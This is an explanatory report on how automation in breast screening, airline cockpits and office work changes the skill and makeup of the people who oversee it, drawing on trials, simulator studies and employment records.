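Breast screening has gone further towards partial automation. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A large Swedish trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10. The readers could see the score. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

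Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and false alarms were no more common. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. In the interim results, radiologists with AI made 44% fewer readings.

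The system reduces the number of readings and also changes what the readers see. In an invented example with round numbers, six of 1,000 scans show cancer, and the software puts 100 scans in the high-risk group, including five of the six with cancer.

| | Two readers for every scan | AI chooses the number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total readings | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Readings of high-risk scans | 200 (10%) | 200 (18%) |
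| Readings of scans that show cancer | 12 (1 in 167) | 11 (1 in 100) |
| Scans that only one person reads | 0 | 900 |
| Cancers that only one person can catch | 0 | 1 |

If the same radiologists share the work, each makes 45% fewer readings but sees nearly as many cancers as before. Most of the practice they lose is on normal scans, but readers also learn from normal scans which findings to leave alone. If the hospital instead cuts the number of readers by 45%, each makes as many readings as before and sees about two-thirds more cancers. The smaller group might also have different skills, depending on which readers the hospital keeps.

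The 900 low-risk scans are harder to read attentively because only one shows cancer, the software has marked it as low risk, and no second radiologist will look at it. This resembles the monitoring work that Bainbridge described. The trial's result suggests that the benefits outweighed this risk, but the overall detection rate doesn't show how often radiologists caught cancers that the software had scored as low risk.

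The record of earlier software is a reason to take the risk seriously. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, after regulators approved it in 1998. In a study of 43 clinics that Mousa describes, radiologists at the seven that introduced the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. In a 2004 test, specialists who used the software found barely half of the cancers in a set of films, while others who read the same films without it found 68%. The gap was widest when the software had missed the cancer, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured readers. The Swedish software is much more accurate, so it misses fewer cancers, but readers may also trust it more.

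The radiologists in the Swedish trial had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI, like the former manual operators whose skills Bainbridge's automated plants relied on. The trial shows that such people work well with the system over a few years. It does not show whether they would keep their skill for longer, which is a concern because doctors in a Polish colonoscopy study found fewer growths without AI after they had got used to working with it. The trial also does not show how well radiologists would do if they had trained with the risk score on the screen from the first day.

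### Minimum reading volumes

Reading mammograms is unusual among overseers' jobs because regulators already require people to keep in practice. Under American federal rules, a radiologist must read at least 960 mammograms every two years, and one who falls short must read under supervision before working independently again. The British screening programme requires at least 5,000 a year.

These rules could start to affect who reads mammograms once AI reduces the number of readings. Suppose ten British radiologists each make 7,000 readings a year, or 70,000 in total. A 44% cut leaves 39,200, enough for only seven people to reach the required 5,000. At least three of the ten must stop or find readings elsewhere. Those who read mammograms for only part of the week are the most likely to stop, so the work would shift towards full-time breast specialists. Nobody would have chosen this composition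 effect, though it might well improve the average reader. It would also leave fewer people to take over if the software failed and every scan needed two readers again.

American radiologists are less exposed, because their minimum is lower and usually only one radiologist reads each scan. They would lose readings only if AI began clearing some scans without a radiologist, which current payment rules discourage.

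A minimum volume keeps readers in practice only if the readings that count towards it exercise the skill. Both minimums were set when a reading meant that a person examined the scan and formed their own opinion. Five thousand readings with the risk score already on the screen may give less practice in finding cancer than the same number without it. Programmes could require some readings without the score, like the manual practice that Bainbridge recommended. They could also add known cancers to the low-risk pile, to keep readers alert and to measure how many they miss.

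## Pilots: workforce records and simulator tests

The law requires airline pilots, like the doctors who read mammograms, to keep in practice. In the United States they must make at least three take-offs and three landings every 90 days, though Puentes (2011), in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, notes that they can do these in a simulator. For most of a normal flight, the autopilot controls the aircraft and the pilots watch it. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic pilot in 1914. Airliners have had flight computers for over forty years, so researchers have been able to test people who have spent most of their careers overseeing machines.

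### From five people in the cockpit to two

Long-distance airliners of the 1950s carried up to five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation aids made the last two unnecessary. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines and other systems, disappeared from new large airliners in the 1980s. By then the Airbus A310 and the Boeing 757 and 767 had introduced the "glass cockpit", in which screens replace dials.

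Two of the new systems took over much of the departed specialists' work. The flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides the autopilot from one point to the next. A central warning system monitors the engines and instruments and alerts the pilots when something fails. The pilots are supposed to check both, for example by estimating for themselves where the descent should begin.

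This was an unusual composition effect, because the people who left were those whose whole job was to know where the aircraft was or how its systems were working. Their departure left the crew with less practice at both, even if no pilot lost any skill. Instructors also noticed changes in individual pilots. Puentes cites a 1980 report that first officers moving from automated aircraft to become captains of older jets needed much more training than usual.

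The second pilot might be the next person to leave the flight deck. According to ALPA's *Global Transport Workers Unite Against Single-Pilot Operations* (2024), some manufacturers are designing airliners to fly with only one pilot. ALPA is a pilots' union, so its members' jobs are at stake as well as safety. An information paper for the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, also defends the two-pilot minimum. ICAO (2025) published it with a warning that changing the rule would take extensive resources.

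In 2010, the captain of an Air India Express Boeing 737 had gone to the toilet when the first officer accidentally disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft dived towards the sea while the captain struggled to get back through the locked door, and he then recovered control. Puentes, drawing on the official report, attributes the first officer's failure to fear, panic and a lack of practice at flying by hand. If the first officer had been the only pilot on board, nobody else could have recovered control. New pilots also learn from experienced ones in the second seat, so removing it could weaken the next generation of captains, much as in Ide's model of novices and experts.

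### Who becomes an airline pilot

For decades after the Second World War, American airlines recruited many of their pilots from the armed forces, which had selected and trained them at public expense. Most new airline pilots now train as civilians. Some pay for their own lessons and build experience in small aircraft. Others join cadet schemes, common in Europe and Asia, in which an airline chooses beginners and arranges their training. Cadet graduates can start as first officers with around 200 hours of flying. They work in automated cockpits almost from the start, whereas former military pilots and flying instructors have first spent years in aircraft that require more flying by hand.

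The United States has moved in the opposite direction. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, Congress passed a law in 2010 that raised the minimum for new first officers from 250 flying hours to 1,500. Both pilots in the crash already had more than 1,500 hours. The requirement took effect in 2013, with lower minimums of 750 hours for military pilots and 1,000 or 1,250 for graduates of approved university aviation courses.

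The rule changes who becomes an airline pilot as well as what experience they bring. A newly qualified commercial pilot still has to fly more than a thousand hours before an airline can hire her, and many people do this by teaching beginners in light aircraft. That favours those who like flying enough to spend a year or two on modest pay, and those whose families can support them. Instructing is quite good preparation for oversight in one respect, because an instructor watches someone else fly and takes over when something goes wrong, but it gives no practice with an airliner's computers.

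Airlines may also fail to attract people who already meet the requirement. Byrnes and Brady (2016), in *Employment motivation of airline pilots in the USA*, describe regional airlines that could not hire enough qualified pilots, although research had found enough in the country. In terms of the Roy model, some qualified people were choosing other work. If the best candidates had the best alternatives, a minimum number of hours would not stop the average quality of recruits from falling.

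Records of hours and licences do not show whether recruits have become more or less skilled, and governments treat the question as open. In the 2019 ICAO paper *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, the United States, Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago warned that new airline pilots around the world vary in training, skill and experience. They asked ICAO to examine whether licensing requirements adequately prepare someone to be a co-pilot.

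### Why pilots choose the job and stay

Evidence on motivation comes mostly from people who are already pilots. In *The influence of initial career motivation on long-term job satisfaction*, Bahrami, Itani and Xu (2026) found that pilots' main reasons for choosing the career were early contact with aviation, an emotional connection to flying and a passion for aircraft. Most of the commercial pilots they interviewed were still satisfied, despite irregular schedules and long absences from home. Many valued technical mastery and a supportive team above money.

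Under a sorting model, if people become pilots because they love flying, and the job turns into watching a computer fly, the keenest should be the first to leave or stop applying. The interviews show no sign of this, but they cannot rule it out, because anyone put off by the automated job at the start would never have become a pilot.

Other pilots are gloomier. AviationPros' *Pilot Survey Reveals High Levels of Stress and Job Insecurity* reports that 43% of the pilots surveyed would not recommend the career to young people, and 40% were concerned that autonomous technology would make pilots redundant. Pilots overall cared most about work-life balance when choosing a job. Those at the start of their careers cared least about it and most about company culture. This could mean that a different kind of person is becoming a pilot, or simply that new pilots are younger and fewer of them have children.

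In *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI*, Harvey (2026) discusses such worries alongside the damage that the pandemic and recent wars have done to the industry. The international federation of pilots' associations supported his global study. Because several shocks arrived together, a decline in pilots' satisfaction would be hard to attribute to automation.

Seniority makes sorting among existing pilots slower than in many jobs. At most large airlines, pay depends on rank, aircraft and years of service, and a pilot who moves to another airline usually starts near the bottom of its seniority list. Better pilots therefore gain little by moving, but they earn no more than worse ones who joined on the same day. Airlines rely on regular tests rather than pay to maintain standards.

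### Hand control and navigation

In an experiment published in 2014, NASA researchers tested what happens when pilots have to do the computers' work themselves. The 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for U.S. airlines and averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All 16 had practised flying on basic instruments during their original training, but only two still practised this at least sometimes without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.

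The pilots' hand control had held up fairly well. On an approach flown by hand using only basic instruments, one pilot drifted off the lateral guidance beam and two off the vertical one, and they quickly broke off the landing to try again. Nobody missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet. The pilots had more trouble abandoning an approach and climbing away. In one hand-flown condition, they missed 12 of the 32 assigned speeds.

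Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learnt but none still practised. Almost everyone could tune the radio and fly to a beacon. The errors came later, when pilots had to keep track of their position and read the next step from the chart. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot made no significant error.

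The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, having secretly switched off the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Lost control of altitude, heading or speed | Diagnosed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

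In the first two rows, losing control means straying from the assigned altitude or heading. In the third, it means flying slowly enough to set off the stall warning. The airspeed failure was the hardest because nothing in the cockpit showed the correct airspeed. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times.

Like the transcriptionist with a faulty draft, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it is and take over. These pilots would have scored almost full marks on a test of noticing alone, but they were weaker at the other two steps. The seven who said they sometimes trained for puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, so practice may need to resemble the failure.

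The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. One explanation is that pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually forget how to do it themselves. But pilots who were always weaker at navigation may also find the computer's work harder to follow. The experiment identified which skills were weak, but it had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

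The results do suggest a reason for concern about new pilots, because hand-flying skills lasted in people who had once learnt them thoroughly. The researchers cautioned that their results might not hold if future training put less emphasis on basic flying. A cadet who never learns to fly by hand that well has less skill to retain, however often she practises later.

### Below the licence standard

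An American study, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), found weaker hand-flying. Thirty airline pilots flew five manoeuvres in a simulator without a briefing: a take-off, an instrument approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach and an engine failure during take-off. They had no flight director, automatic throttle or moving map. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

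The average grade for every manoeuvre was below 4. Take-offs scored highest, at 3.2, and holding patterns, which pilots almost never fly on basic instruments, scored lowest, at less than 2.4. A grade of 3 means the pilot made minor deviations and promptly corrected them, so most of this flying was imprecise rather than dangerous. The study has no earlier grades for these pilots. All of them must once have met the licence standard, but they would usually have known which manoeuvres to expect in a test, so the lack of a briefing may account for part of the gap between that standard and these grades.

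The pilots did not seem to know how much their skills had declined. Almost four-fifths agreed that their basic instrument skills had worsened over time, yet all of them agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on basic instruments alone. If an airline lets pilots decide how much practice they need, they may therefore ask for too little.

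Gillen expected pilots of smaller airliners to do better than pilots of large ones. Both groups fly similar hours, but in a typical 20-hour sequence of flights, pilots of smaller airliners may make 12 to 15 take-offs and landings, while pilots of large ones may make only two. He found no significant difference between the groups. With 18 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, and a five-point scale, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Gillen also notes that the pilots of large aircraft had more experience in older cockpits. Better early learning could have made up for less recent practice, in which case a composition effect would have hidden a within-person change.

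### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

Two German studies measured accuracy in finer detail. The first, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared groups of pilots at opposite ends of a major European airline.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
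| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Outside the licence limits in the test | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

In the simulator, each pilot was flying a routine approach to Munich when the autopilot failed, and had to land by hand without a flight director. The display shows how far the aircraft is from the ideal path, and a pilot fails a licence test by straying more than one mark on its scale. There were only nine failures in total, and a gap this large between captains and first officers would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence of a difference in accuracy is much stronger, with the captains' typical deviation more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically.

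The comparison goes against the idea that experience protects skill, since the captains had more than four times as many hours. But the groups differed in more than practice. The captains were 20 years older and flew a simulated aircraft more than four times as heavy. In their two most recent simulator sessions, they had worked mainly on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Haslbeck and colleagues cite research in which experienced pilots' landing skills declined little with age, but they acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate practice from age and experience.

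The second study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), filled in the missing combinations. Haslbeck and Hoermann divided 126 pilots into four groups by rank (first officer or captain) and fleet (short-haul or long-haul), which let them compare pilots of the same rank who flew different routes. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent flying practice was a better predictor than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the same type of aircraft.

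Both studies used randomly chosen pilots, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for a flying test. In the first, the airline put the test on the pilots' work schedules, and the only volunteers were two who replaced captains who were ill. But choosing randomly within a fleet does not remove differences between fleets, because pilots often have some say in which aircraft they fly, and those who enjoy frequent landings may prefer short-haul.

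Pilots' choice between short-haul and long-haul could make one group less accurate than the other without changing anyone's skill. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of an airline's pilots like flying by hand and stray 0.2 marks from the ideal path on average, while another 50 dislike it and stray 0.4. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second choose short-haul, and the rest fly long-haul, the short-haul pilots stray 0.24 marks on average and the long-haul pilots stray 0.36, which is 50% further.

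This kind of selection probably doesn't explain everything, because long-haul pilots get fewer landings and research on other physical skills also finds that recent practice matters. A stronger test would measure the same pilots before they change fleets and again a year later. *Flying the Needles* recommends that long-haul pilots sometimes fly short-haul routes, either regularly or through more frequent transfers. An airline that did this could run the test at little extra cost by checking whether the pilots' accuracy improved when they returned to short flights.

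Total hours predicted accuracy less well than recent practice, so for pilots already in the job, career flying hours are a poor way to find out who can still land without the autopilot. These results do not show that the 1,500-hour rule is useless, because even the short-haul first officers in the first study averaged more than 3,000 hours. The difference between 250 hours and 1,500 may matter much more than the difference between 3,000 and 15,000.

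### Incident reports from older and newer cockpits

If automation has made pilots worse at flying by hand, incident reports might reflect it. Puentes searched pilots' reports in a confidential NASA system for hand-flown approaches that were unstable, for example because the aircraft was not properly lined up or was at the wrong speed. He excluded cases that weather or air traffic control could have caused.

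For aircraft with traditional cockpits in 1993 and 1994, 36 of 998 reports (3.6%) met his criteria. For aircraft with advanced cockpits in 2009 and 2010, 30 of 930 (3.2%) did. The difference was not statistically significant. He also found no significant difference between international and domestic pilots, or between regional airlines (17 of 129 reports) and major ones (42 of 455).

This does not clearly contradict the simulator tests, because the numbers are too small to rule out a substantial change. By a standard calculation, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 45% to a rise of about 45% between the two periods. The comparison also uses the wrong denominator for measuring skill, because Puentes divided hand-flown errors by all the reports he had selected instead of by the number of hand-flown approaches. If pilots of newer aircraft flew only half as many approaches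 by hand, a similar share of reports would mean that they made nearly twice as many errors per hand-flown approach.

Pilots also choose what to report. They can gain some immunity from punishment by reporting an incident, and they may leave out or embellish details. Puentes concluded that voluntary reports cannot reveal differences in manual flying between cockpits or types of airline. His result is a reason not to use incident reports as proof of decline. It does little to weaken the evidence from simulators, where everyone faces the same task and a machine or an examiner records their performance.

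### Permission to practise

Pilots could maintain their skills by switching off some of the automation in good weather, but whether they do depends partly on their airline. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association. Only 36% of the pilots surveyed said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, and 92% wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected switches between automatic and manual flight.

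The 36% in IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* covers only policies on manual flying "without any limitations", so the other airlines do not necessarily forbid it. The next question in the survey covered policies that allow it within specific limits. Some limits are sensible, since hand-flying in busy airspace leaves pilots less attention for other traffic.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a more recent survey, in which a training consultancy questioned training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Thirty percent admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. Such airlines would find it hard to reward good hand-flying, as employers do with checking skill. All the European airlines said they had this knowledge, though Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, questioned some of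 the answers.

Respondents also said that less experienced pilots tended to practise flying by hand less than experienced ones. If so, differences between recruits may grow after they join, because those who learnt to fly by hand before joining are also the most willing to keep doing it. One reason pilots avoid this practice, even though it would improve their flying, is that airlines record flight data for safety and flag unusual deviations. A pilot who flies by hand a little roughly may attract attention that leaving the autopilot on would avoid.

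Advani also described data from one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The landings were not necessarily bad, so the habit might not have shown up in a record of bad landings.

Regulators have mostly responded with training and advice. The four governments that wrote to ICAO in 2019 wanted it to measure pilots' dependence on automation, define the manual skills pilots need and recommend ways to maintain them. They described American requirements for simulator training in manual arrivals and departures, slow flight, and recovery from stalls and bounced landings. American pilots must also practise flying without reliable airspeed, the failure that most troubled the NASA volunteers. According to Halldale's *Training Highlights from ICAO A40*, Canada now has pilots demonstrate hand-flying at their annual proficiency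 checks.

Others want more practice on real flights. Advani argues that simulators are too forgiving and cannot fully reproduce traffic, fatigue and surprise. Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* proposes combining regular simulator exercises with manual flying on normal flights when conditions are safe. The American regulator encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities for such flying. The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. It recommends that pilots assess the risk first, and its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) states that its recommendations are not mandatory.

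International rulemaking has been slow. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that an ICAO working group found many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. In April 2026, nearly seven years after the four governments' request, Straume's *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)* still listed automation dependency among the panel's active work items.

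Most of these measures are meant to change the skills of people who are already pilots. A stricter annual check can also change who remains by removing those who fail. The proposal to review whether a licence prepares someone for an airline job is more relevant to who enters the profession. None of the measures would raise pay for pilots who are good at flying by hand.

### Fewer accidents with less practice

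The strongest objection to this concern is that flying has become much safer. Fatal accidents per airline flight have fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s, while pilots have handed more of their work to automation. Puentes cites an official count of two fatal airline accidents in the United States between 2006 and 2011. Even the governments that asked ICAO to act on automation dependency agreed that automation had improved safety.

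The fall in accidents shows that aircraft, crews and the systems around them work better together than they used to. Better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings have helped. But the accident rate depends on both how often pilots have to rescue a flight and how well they do it. The table uses invented figures for accidents that happen when a pilot has to take over unexpectedly.

| | Less automation | More automation |
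|---|---|---|
| Unexpected takeovers per million flights | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that the pilots fail | 1% | 3% |
| Accidents per million flights | 1 | 0.3 |

Accidents fall by 70% even though the pilots are three times as likely to fail when they are needed. If the pilots had kept their old skill, accidents would have fallen by 90%. The decline in skill is a reason to find out how much safety more practice could add, but not a reason to go back to less automation, because a passenger would still prefer the more automated aircraft.

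Accident reports can also mislead in the other direction. The 2019 ICAO paper cites a finding that a manual flying error contributed to 92% of accidents worldwide that involved control of the flight path between 2009 and 2016. In the invented example, the pilots' failure contributes to every accident before and after automation, so a high share isn't evidence that their skill has declined. To measure a decline, investigators would also need to know how often pilots took over successfully, and most successful takeovers don't lead to an accident investigation.

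Past accident rates also come from a particular group of overseers. Many learnt to fly before they worked with advanced automation, and all the airlines tested their pilots regularly. That group is changing. In Gillen's study, 46% of pilots had already spent two years or less in older cockpits, and today's new recruits may never fly in one. The record also comes mainly from crews of two, in which one pilot can catch the other's mistake. If each pilot missed one failure in ten, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred, a tenth as many as either would miss alone.

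## Employment records: who is hired and who leaves

Seniority lists slow sorting among airline pilots, and long training slows it among radiologists. People can enter and leave most office jobs more easily. Tax and payroll records show the pay and employers of millions of office workers over time, but not how well they can check a machine's output, so researchers have to use pay and experience as rough substitutes for skill.

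### Why average pay is misleading

Suppose five of the ten people in a job earn $60,000 and the other five earn $40,000, so the average is $50,000. A machine then takes over some of the work. Two of the lower-paid people leave, and everyone who stays takes a 4% pay cut. The average rises to $50,400, although nobody earns more than before.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Technology and Labor Displacement* by following individuals across job changes in American earnings records from 1978 to 2016. They measured exposure to new technology by comparing the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They call a technology labour-saving if it resembles an occupation's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. They then compared people of similar age and past earnings who worked in the same industry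 but different occupations, or in the same occupation but different industries.

The table gives the estimated effect of raising a job's exposure from the median to the 90th percentile.

| | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in the job after ten years | 2.7–3.9% lower | Higher |
| Earnings of existing workers over the next five years | 2.2–2.9% lower | 1–1.7% lower |
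| Existing workers who lose most | No clear difference by age or pay | Older and better-paid workers (4.6% for the best-paid 5%) |
| Extra risk of job loss within five years | 1.1 percentage points, somewhat more for the lower-paid | About zero for the lower-paid 75%, 1.5 points for the next 20%, 3.8 points for the best-paid 5% |
| Newcomers' earnings, relative to what similar existing workers earned before | No clear change | 2.4–4.1% higher |

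Estimates based on average pay in the exposed jobs imply that labour-saving technology lowered earnings by only about 0.4% over five years, but the people who had held those jobs lost 2.2% to 2.9%. Kogan and colleagues think the difference is probably due to changes in who held the jobs.

They attribute the losses of the best-paid workers to some skills being tied to a particular generation of technology. A worker who has mastered the old equipment has more to lose when new equipment arrives, which newcomers may already know how to use. This would be a problem for oversight if, as Bainbridge argued, checking the new system requires knowledge of the old way of working.

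An AI system that writes drafts for people to correct could have both kinds of effect, because it replaces routine writing and also changes which skills the rest of the job needs. The workforce would probably change gradually. In a group of 100 workers, the extra risk from labour-augmenting technology would lead to about 0.2 job losses among the five best-paid workers and about 0.3 among the next twenty, or one extra job loss for every 200 workers over five years. About 17% of workers lose their jobs in that time anyway.

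These figures leave out experts who left for better jobs. Kogan and colleagues could not tell whether people left voluntarily, so they counted a job loss only when someone changed employer and also had a large fall in earnings. The Roy model suggests that a job may lose its ablest people to better jobs, so the records could miss an important part of the sorting.

### When a whole occupation shrinks

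*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed workers in Sweden from 1985, when they were 36 or younger, until 2013, and found the largest losses among the lowest-paid. The study classed an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by at least a quarter, and confirmed that these occupations also did badly in Sweden. It compared people in declining occupations with people in other occupations who were of the same sex and similar in age, education, income and location.

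On average, people who started in declining occupations earned 2% to 5% less over the 28 years than similar workers elsewhere. Those in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8% to 11%. They also spent about 63 more days unemployed.

Only 29% of workers were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013. The share was 11 percentage points lower for people who had started in declining occupations than for similar workers in other occupations. The gap shrank to 4.5 points when Edin and colleagues also compared similar occupations and industries. Both the lowest-paid and the highest-paid thirds seemed more likely to leave than the middle third. The evidence for both groups is weak, because the estimate for the highest-paid was imprecise and the result for the lowest-paid became less clear after adjusting for age, sex and region.

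If the pattern is real and pay reflects checking skill, the group could lose some of its best and worst checkers while its average skill stays about the same. Losing the best checkers would matter most for subtle errors that only a few people can find.

Edin and colleagues used a version of the Roy model to explain the pattern. In their example, typists can become cashiers. If workers could switch jobs freely, the best typists would lose the most earnings when demand for typing fell, because few of them would be equally outstanding as cashiers. The worst typists would lose less, because they could earn nearly as much by becoming cashiers. The model matches the Swedish results only if abler workers find new jobs more quickly and some workers lose jobs they would like to keep. Low earners then leave mainly because they lose their jobs, while high earners leave by choice to avoid the decline.

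The American and Swedish results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kogan and colleagues separated two types of technology, while the Swedish study looked at declining occupations, which may have been exposed to both. An earlier version of Kogan and colleagues' paper, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, used a measure that mixed the two types and found displacement at both the bottom and the top of the pay range. Separating them showed that the large losses at the top came from labour-augmenting technology.

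Workers in the two studies also had different alternatives. In the American comparison, a clerk whose job disappears in one industry may find the same job in another. When a whole occupation shrinks, as in the Swedish study, she is more likely to have to learn a new one, which is harder for people who could earn little elsewhere. The Swedish study also covers 28 years instead of five, so long spells of unemployment have more time to add up. Swedish unions and retraining programmes may have reduced the average loss, though Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, estimated less precisely.

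### Where call centre workers go

In call centres, a more recent case, chatbots now answer many of the questions that customers used to ask a person. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

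Revelio, a workforce analytics company, also looked at which jobs people moved to from call centres in middle-income countries. Only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get the most from a product) or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Most of the movers seem to have had limited alternatives, so these results do not fit the simple explanation that the best workers foresee automation and leave for better jobs. But the 10.8% could still include many of the strongest call handlers, since technical support needs some of the same skills as checking a chatbot's answers. Testing this would require comparing the movers' earlier performance with that of the people who stayed.

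Much less is known about the workers who stay. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* argues that companies need fewer beginners and expect more of their remaining staff, including handling complex cases and overseeing AI. This is a consultancy's view of what employers want, and the report does not test whether the remaining staff can do this work.

The decline is also uneven. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, although entry-level jobs are a worry. That industry includes much more than call centres. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that better language tools make it easier to move work between countries. A company could therefore employ fewer customer service workers in a rich country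 and more in a poorer one, which would change who its overseers are even if their total number stayed the same.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

A workforce can also change without anyone being pushed out, if employers stop hiring beginners to replace those who leave. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how well language models could do or speed up their tasks.

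Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

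The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs and elsewhere have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but employers have cut back more on hiring young workers for exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite similar findings on entry-level jobs by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Tucker (2026). They also cite Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so hiring may not fully explain the gap everywhere.

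The effect of AI on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. In jobs where people mostly handed tasks over, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. The relationship was much weaker for older workers. In jobs where people mostly used Claude for help, employment of young people showed no clear decline, and employment of those aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. Jobs that consist of handing work to a machine and checking the result probably belong mainly to the first group, so they may take on the fewest beginners.

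If employers now hire fewer young people, they may be choosing only the best applicants. This would improve oversight by changing who does it, provided employers can recognise the ability it requires. Stricter selection might also make starting pay rise faster in jobs more exposed to automation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and young recruits' starting pay. This is only weak evidence against stricter selection, because employers often pay all beginners much the same.

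It is also unclear whether the missing beginners will enter these jobs later. Someone aged 22 to 25 in late 2022 was about 26 to 29 by June 2026. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was only 5 to 7 percentage points for people aged 26 to 30, depending on the sample, compared with 18 to 19 for those aged 22 to 25. The smaller gap may mean that some people are starting a few years late. However, many of the 26- to 30-year-olds had started before hiring slowed, so the gap could still widen at older ages as the younger group ages.

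### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either could have hurt young people in jobs exposed to AI, even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. For workers aged 22 to 25 at firms present since 2018, the table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

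| Adjustment | Difference, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the result, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of interest rates on office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes the result little.

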